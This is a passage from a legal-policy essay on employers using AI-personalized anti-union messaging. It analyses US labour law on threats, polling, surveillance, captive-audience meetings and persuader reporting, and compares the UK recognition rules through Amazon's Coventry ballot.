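American employees have no works council to negotiate such an agreement for them. To be represented collectively, they usually have to vote for a union, and the law lets the employer campaign against unionizing. In Case C, management could break the law by gathering data to tune its messages, even if every message is lawful.

### What employers have done so far

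Employers already campaign against unions through the software that staff need for work. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, collected 142 documents on organizing drives at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University, including news reports, legal filings, academic studies and organizers' own accounts. One recurring tactic, which they call "screaming", is flooding employees with anti-union messages through digital channels. They counted 10 instances in the documents on Amazon, 8 in those on Starbucks and 6 in those on Boston University.

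Amazon used large screens at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, to warn workers about the dangers of signing a union card. Management also sent emails, texts and app notifications, often with a link to its anti-union website. Many of these messages reached workers' own phones through A to Z, the app Amazon uses to manage its staff. Boston University sent anti-union emails to employees who weren't receiving the union's emails.

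Reiber helped organize the union at Boston University, and the researchers left out employers' statements because they distrust them. They chose these three campaigns because earlier reporting had found that technology played a large part in them. The study is good evidence that employers use these channels, but it can't show how common the practice is, and it gives only one side's account of the motives.

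No published account seems to show that an employer used AI to write anti-union messages or adjusted them based on workers' responses. The Amazon and Boston University campaigns relied on volume and reach. The best-documented use of data analysis was to predict where a campaign might start. Documents leaked in 2020 showed that Whole Foods, which Amazon owns, ranked its stores on a "heat map" by their risk of unionizing. According to a 2026 white paper by Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji for the privacy group EPIC and the National Institute for Workers' Rights, the map used more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity, calls to a personnel tip line and the distance to a union office. It scored stores rather than people and did not determine the wording of messages.

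The white paper calls its subject "algorithmic unionbusting" and defines this as using workplace technology to identify, coerce or oust organizers, a definition that doesn't include persuasion. It reports that employers used electronic surveillance in 14% of union elections in 1999 and 32% in 2021. These figures come from surveys of union organizers, who have reason to look for surveillance but may miss it when it is well hidden, so the true share could be higher or lower. Frerick and colleagues also cite an estimate by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, that American employers spend over $1.5 billion a year on avoiding unions. That budget could cover a language model and A/B tests, which is a reason to expect campaigns tuned with them but not evidence that any have been run.

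It is hard to say how much anti-union messages change votes. Amazon campaigned hard in Bessemer and at JFK8, its warehouse on Staten Island. Workers in Bessemer rejected the union in 2021 and 2022, while workers at JFK8 voted for one in 2022. Reiber and colleagues think employers' messages work by displaying power through their consistency and reach, not by answering the workers' arguments. If that is right, better wording would add little. But the researchers didn't test the idea, and the experiments on the public give some reason to doubt it, because some arguments persuaded people much more than others.

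A survey experiment by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, William Kimball and Thomas Kochan gives a better idea of which subjects matter to workers. They showed American workers pairs of imaginary labour organizations with randomly varied features and asked which one each worker would rather join. Workers valued collective bargaining and benefits such as health insurance, and were warier of strikes. Management would probably learn the same thing within a few rounds of testing, and the software in Case C would then send many messages about strikes. The study measured workers' preferences, however, not how much a message from their employer would sway them.

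### Opinions, threats and predictions

The National Labor Relations Act covers most private-sector employees in the United States. Section 8(a)(1) forbids employers to interfere with, restrain or coerce employees who exercise their right to organize. Section 8(c), which Congress added in 1947, protects an employer's views, arguments and opinions as long as they contain "no threat of reprisal or force or promise of benefit". Management in Case C may therefore tell all its American staff that a union would be bad for the firm and that dues are a waste of money, and may urge them to vote no.

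Predictions are harder to judge, because an employer who predicts job losses can often cause them. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Gissel Packing* (1969) that an employer may predict the effects of unionization if the prediction rests on objective fact and concerns "demonstrably probable consequences beyond his control." One employer in the case told workers that the firm's finances were precarious and that a strike could close the plant. The union hadn't yet made any demands, so the firm had no basis for assuming it would strike, and the Court agreed with the NLRB that the statements were a threat.

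Suppose a language model drafts three versions of a message for Case C. One says the site will close if the union wins, which is a threat. Another says the firm's largest customer buys 40% of its output and may cancel if deliveries stop for ten days. If the contract contains that cancellation term, this is a lawful prediction about a strike. The third says many unionized sites in the industry have closed. This version is the hardest to judge, because it makes no explicit prediction but leaves the reader to infer one.

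The Court in *Gissel* also explained that such hints count because employees depend on their employer and so tend to pick up implications "that might be more readily dismissed by a more disinterested ear". This is the clearest recognition of the employer's power in any of the laws on workplace messages. American labour law doesn't require significant harm, as the AI Act's ban on manipulation does. The words need only reasonably tend to coerce an employee, and nobody has to prove that anyone changed their vote.

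As under the AI Act, the employer's intention usually doesn't matter, so an employer can't excuse a threat by saying that the software selected the third version and no manager asked for a threat. Tuning is likely to produce threats because fear gets attention.

One common warning is that a union would come between employees and their managers. From 1985, under a decision called *Tri-Cast*, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, treated this warning as lawful almost automatically. In 2024 it overruled *Tri-Cast* in a case about Starbucks, and it now judges each such statement by the *Gissel* standard. In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026), Crystal Carey, the Board's general counsel and in effect its chief prosecutor, asks the Board to return to *Tri-Cast*. Under the current rule, a message saying that "you won't be able to bring a problem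 straight to your manager any more" is risky, partly because it is inaccurate, since the Act lets employees present grievances themselves even where they have a union.

The Board restricts falsehoods less than threats. Since 1982 it has generally refused to set an election aside because one side lied, reasoning that voters can recognize propaganda and discount it. It makes an exception for forged documents, which would cover an AI-generated leaflet that appears to come from the union. If a model invents a figure for dues at another company, the employer will probably face no penalty, while an unsupported forecast about its own site could be illegal. This is an odd result for AI-written campaigns, in which the most persuasive settings also produced the most inaccurate claims. The Board's confidence in voters dates from when campaigns relied on a few leaflets that everyone read and could argue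 about, and it seems less justified when each employee gets different claims.

The penalties have been weak, since the Board can't fine an employer for breaking the Act. It can order a new election and make the firm post a notice. But under a 2023 decision, *Cemex*, if the employer commits violations serious enough to overturn the election, the Board can order it to bargain with the union without another vote. A federal appeals court enforced that decision in 2026, and Carey plans to challenge it. While it stands, one unreviewed message sent to hundreds of people could lead the Board to throw out an election the firm won and order it to bargain.

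### The data behind a lawful message

Even if a lawyer removes every threat from Case C's drafts, management still has to find out which lawful message works on which employees, and most of the legal risk comes from finding that out.

The survey about employees' "concerns" is the most obvious problem. An employer that starts asking for complaints during a union campaign implies that it will fix them if the union loses, and the Board treats this as an unlawful promise unless the employer rebuts the implication. A firm that has run the same survey every spring for years may continue, but one that buys a survey tool in the week after the union appears probably may not use it, even if every question is polite.

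Some surveys also amount to a poll on the union. An employer may poll its staff to check a union's claim that it has a majority, but only if it tells them the purpose, promises not to retaliate, uses a secret ballot and hasn't otherwise created a coercive atmosphere. Once the union has asked for an official election, the Board sees no legitimate reason for a separate poll. Suppose Case C's survey asks "What worries you most about a union?" and offers dues, strikes, slower decisions and "nothing" as answers. Anyone who picks "nothing" has told management how they will probably vote. The software needs to know who gave each answer to personalize its next message, so the survey can't be a secret ballot.

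A request to employees can count as a poll even if it doesn't look like one. The steel company Allegheny Ludlum had filmed its employees for an anti-union video, and in 2001 the Board ruled that an employer may not make individual workers openly agree or refuse to take part in such a video. It may ask for volunteers in a general announcement, with assurances that no one will be rewarded or punished for their answer. By the same reasoning, a button marked "I'm voting no" under an email is unlawful if the firm can see who pressed it and who didn't.

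It is less clear whether the firm may record who opened an anti-union email or how long they watched a video. Employers may notice what happens openly at work, but they may not go out of their way to spy on organizing. Opening a message from management isn't union activity, and many email tools log it by default. A firm that has logged opens on all its newsletters for years is fairly safe legally. If a firm instead turns on tracking for this campaign, combines the results with survey answers and scores each employee's likely union support, that looks much more like surveillance of union views. The Board doesn't appear to have decided such a case.

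Personalized messages can also break section 8(a)(1) by leading employees to reasonably believe that their employer is watching their union activities, even if it isn't. For example, an employer might send a message that begins "We know some of you were told on Tuesday that pay will rise by 10%" only to the twelve people who met an organizer that day. Even if the rest of the message is a fair argument about pay, the opening would lead the twelve to think that someone had reported them.

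Perversely, an employer can avoid breaking this rule by making its personalization subtle enough that employees don't feel watched. The law still forbids actual surveillance, but somebody has to discover it. Employees who file a charge with the Board don't need to produce the logs themselves, because its investigators can demand records. But they do need enough evidence to start an investigation, and two colleagues who find different warnings in their emails may not have enough.

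A careful employer could avoid most of these problems with a test that stores no names, which might also fall outside a German works council's right over monitoring tools. The test would compare total opens for two lawyer-approved messages. Detecting a difference between open rates of 20% and 25% takes about 1,100 people per version, by the sample-size formula for A/B tests, and a large warehouse employs enough people for that. The employer could do even better by having a consultant test the wording on paid volunteers elsewhere. The firm would then collect nothing from its own staff, and section 8(a)(1) would hardly restrict the tuning.

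Experiments on the public suggest that an employer using AI-optimized persuasion would lose little persuasive power by giving up personalization. So the American rules protect employees from their employer learning how they will vote, which matters a good deal to anyone who fears for their job, but do much less to protect them from a very effective message.

### Messages that staff must hear

For decades, employers' strongest tool was the captive-audience meeting, which the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) allowed from 1948 until it ruled against Amazon in November 2024. According to Blanchfield (2026), a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, Amazon held these meetings every 45 minutes, six days a week, during the JFK8 campaign. In its announcement, *Board Rules Captive-Audience Meetings Unlawful*, the NLRB said that requiring attendance under threat of discipline tends to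 coerce employees.

An employer may still hold voluntary meetings. It must tell employees beforehand what the meeting is about, that nothing will happen to them if they stay away, and that it will keep no record of attendance. If the last condition applied to messages, it would rule out most of what Case C's software does. If the firm puts its anti-union video in the system that staff use for compulsory training and marks it as required, the video is effectively a meeting, and a log of who finished it is an attendance record. An ordinary email is different because nobody faces discipline for deleting it.

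Some messages fall between these because employees can't avoid them in practice. Reiber and colleagues note that employers package anti-union messages with necessary work communications, and Frerick and colleagues describe the result as a digital captive audience. A warehouse worker who opens an app to check tomorrow's shift first has to get past a notification about union dues. The 2024 ruling probably doesn't cover this, because the employer compels the worker to open the app but not to read the notification. It is unclear how much weight that distinction deserves, since a worker can look away from a notification more easily than leave a meeting, but the app can also reach them at home and at night.

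The ruling still appears to be in force in early December 2026, though probably not for long. Carey has asked the Board to reverse it in a case involving UPS Supply Chain Solutions, and has told regional offices to apply existing law in the meantime. The law firm Jackson Lewis notes that Republicans now have a 3–1 majority on the Board and expects the Board to move toward Carey's priorities. In September the new majority overturned a precedent for the first time, one on discipline for workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

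Amazon has asked the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit to strike the ruling down, and argued on 18 May 2026 that it violates the company's freedom of speech. The Board's lawyer replied that the issue is coercion, because employees can be fired if they don't attend. The judges may not rule on either argument. The Board announced the new rule without applying it to Amazon's past meetings, and Campbell (2026), in *11th Circ. Doubts Amazon's Appeal Of Captive Audience Ban*, reports that the judges doubted whether the company has standing to challenge it.

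CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that represents employers, advises that threats, interrogation and promises would remain illegal even after a reversal. It adds that more than ten states have their own restrictions on these meetings.

The state laws are in trouble too. California's SB 399 went further than most. It barred employers from punishing an employee who declined to attend a meeting on the employer's political or religious views, including its views on unions, or who declined "to receive communications" about them. It would have been the most useful state law in Case C because an employee could have unsubscribed from the campaign without being punished.

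Business groups sued before California's captive-audience meeting law took effect, and a district court blocked it. *Ninth Circuit Invalidates CA Captive-Audience Meeting Law* (Bruenig, 2026) reports that the appeals court upheld that order in October 2026. California argued that its law regulated only the punishment, not the speech. The court answered that nobody could tell whether an employer had broken the law without examining what it had said at the meeting. It therefore applied the strictest test in American free-speech law, which few restrictions survive. It also rejected the argument that employees are a captive audience, because courts have applied that idea only to rules that cover speech on any topic or to places the government owns.

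The ruling concerns a preliminary order, and the court didn't decide whether federal labour law overrides the state's. But the ruling binds federal trial courts in the western states, including Oregon and Washington, which have similar laws. A state could try again with a rule that doesn't depend on a message's subject, such as a right to ignore any employer message that isn't needed for the job. Such a rule would also cover Case B's weekend invitations. Employers would reasonably object that "needed for the job" is vague.

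### The employers' case

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief opposing California's law on free-speech grounds. The Supreme Court firmly supported the principle behind that position in 2008, when it wrote that Congress wanted "uninhibited, robust, and wide-open debate in labor disputes" and struck down an earlier California law that kept employers from using state money to campaign against unions. The principle helps more than one side, because a state that can protect workers from an employer's views on unions could also protect them from the employer's views on racism. The Ninth Circuit relied partly on a decision against a Florida law that restricted mandatory workplace meetings on certain topics, including diversity training.

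Employers add that their staff need to hear both sides to make an informed choice. A union organizer has little reason to dwell on dues, strikes or the months a first contract can take. Workers at JFK8 who won their election in April 2022 still had no contract when Reiber and colleagues wrote. Unlike employers, unions can visit voters at home during a campaign, ask them how they will vote and promise higher pay. Employers must also give unions voters' names and contact details before the election. From a manager's point of view, the law already restrains employers more than unions, and a limit on company email would add to the imbalance.

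The law treats employers and unions differently because a union can't dismiss anyone. Voters can judge a union's promise of a raise for themselves, but an employer that promises a raise can also take it away. The two sides also have unequal access to the workplace. Under a 2019 Board decision, an employer may generally stop employees from using its email system to organize, while it uses the same system to campaign.

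The argument from informed choice is better than its critics usually allow, and it gives management a strong claim to be heard. But it doesn't support tailoring messages to each person. If employees need to know what dues cost in order to choose, so do those the software predicts won't care about dues. An employer that sends the dues figure to one group and the strike warning to another leaves each group less informed than if it had sent everyone both. Management can't easily defend a message as information while withholding it from people it wouldn't persuade.

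Free speech is a better defence of tuning, and it could also limit laws about the data. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to tailor their sales pitches to doctors. Personalized anti-union messages are fairly similar to those pitches. But the Vermont law singled out marketing and those who do it, and the Court suggested that a more general privacy law would be easier to defend. A rule against recording which employees open non-essential messages, on any subject, would have a better chance of being upheld than one aimed at union campaigns.

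### Does the AI vendor have to register?

Employees may want to know who wrote a campaign message. The Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act of 1959 requires consultants known as "persuaders" to report agreements to persuade employees, directly or indirectly, about organizing. They must file within 30 days of making the agreement, and the employer must report what it paid after its financial year ends. Anyone can read the forms.

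The Act exempts advice to the employer from its reporting requirement, and consultants have long relied on this exemption. Under the Labor Department's reading, a consultant who talks to workers must file a report, but one who writes the manager's speech need not, as long as the manager is free to change it. In 2016, the Obama administration issued a rule that would have required these speechwriters to file too. A federal judge in Texas blocked the rule, and the Trump administration withdrew it in 2018.

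A software vendor could fall on either side of this line, depending on its product:

- A company that sells a general tool for staff newsletters doesn't have to file because a customer used it against a union. It never agreed to persuade anyone.
- A vendor that drafts anti-union emails for managers to approve and send is probably giving advice, like the ghostwriter.
- A vendor that runs a chatbot which answers employees' questions about the union has a weaker claim to the exemption, since its product talks to the workers and nobody at the firm reviews each answer.
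- The same goes for software that writes and sends a new version to each person. The exemption assumes that the employer can accept or reject a draft, and here no one sees it beforehand.

No court or agency seems to have ruled on the last two. The vendor would argue that the employer is the speaker and the software is only its tool, like a printing press. That is plausible if the employer's own staff configure and run the software, but less so if the vendor's team chooses the arguments, monitors the results and adjusts the campaign every week, as a human persuader would.

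Another clause of the Act, which may cover more vendors, requires consultants to report agreements to supply an employer with information about the activities of employees or a union during a labour dispute. A vendor that gives management a list of employees scored by likely union support seems to be doing this, and the list would be hard to describe as advice. The form would disclose the agreement and the fee but not the scores. Employees would still know more than they do now, and a union could use the disclosure as grounds for a charge under section 8(a)(1).

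### The Amazon ballot in Coventry

If an employer in Britain won't recognize a union voluntarily, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order a ballot. The GMB union lost such a ballot at Amazon's Coventry warehouse in July 2024 by 28 votes, with 49.5% in favour. About 2,600 people voted, so 15 of them (0.6%) could have reversed the result by switching sides. Even a weak campaign could therefore decide a ballot this close.

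The GMB accused Amazon of making staff sit through hour-long anti-union seminars. It also began legal action over QR codes displayed in the warehouse that generated an email cancelling the reader's union membership. Amazon said employees were free to choose whether to join a union. The dispute was about access and pressure, and nobody appears to have alleged that Amazon used AI to tune its messages. However, an employer could place such codes beside different posters and count the scans to learn which poster led to more union resignations.

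British law lists unfair practices that both the employer and the union must avoid once the recognition procedure reaches a certain stage, rather than trying to separate opinions from predictions as *Gissel* does. These practices include paying people for their votes, threatening them, coercing them to reveal how they will vote and using "undue influence". The statute doesn't define undue influence, and unions have seldom succeeded with complaints about unfair practices. An email that plays on a fear the software found in an employee's survey answers might count as undue influence, but a union couldn't rely on that.

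Under the rules that applied in Coventry, a union also had to show that the practice had changed, or was likely to change, a worker's vote or intention to vote. This is normally difficult because few people admit that a message swayed them. It is easier when the employer tunes its campaign, because the employer's logs record which version worked best and by how much. The employer could avoid creating this evidence only by not measuring the results.

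Britain has no general ban on compulsory meetings. The official code of practice for recognition ballots gives the union time with the workforce, including meetings in working hours, and says the union should get extra mass meetings if the employer holds more than it does. This approach avoids the American free speech problem because it does not restrict what the employer says, so no court has to examine the topic. The Employment Rights Act 2025 extends the approach by providing for agreements that let unions reach staff digitally as well as in person.

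In Case C, the equivalent would be a right for the union to send messages through the same system, to the same people and as often as management does. The union could even have the software tune its messages. That would treat the two campaigns equally, but employees would face two optimizers instead of one. Equal access also wouldn't limit what management learns from employees' responses. British law covers some of that separately. Data protection law gives union membership special protection, much as the EU's does, and regulations from 2010 forbid lists of union members or activists compiled so that employers can discriminate against them. A score for likely union support might fall outside those regulations if management used it only to choose emails, but not if it also reached the manager who decides on promotions.
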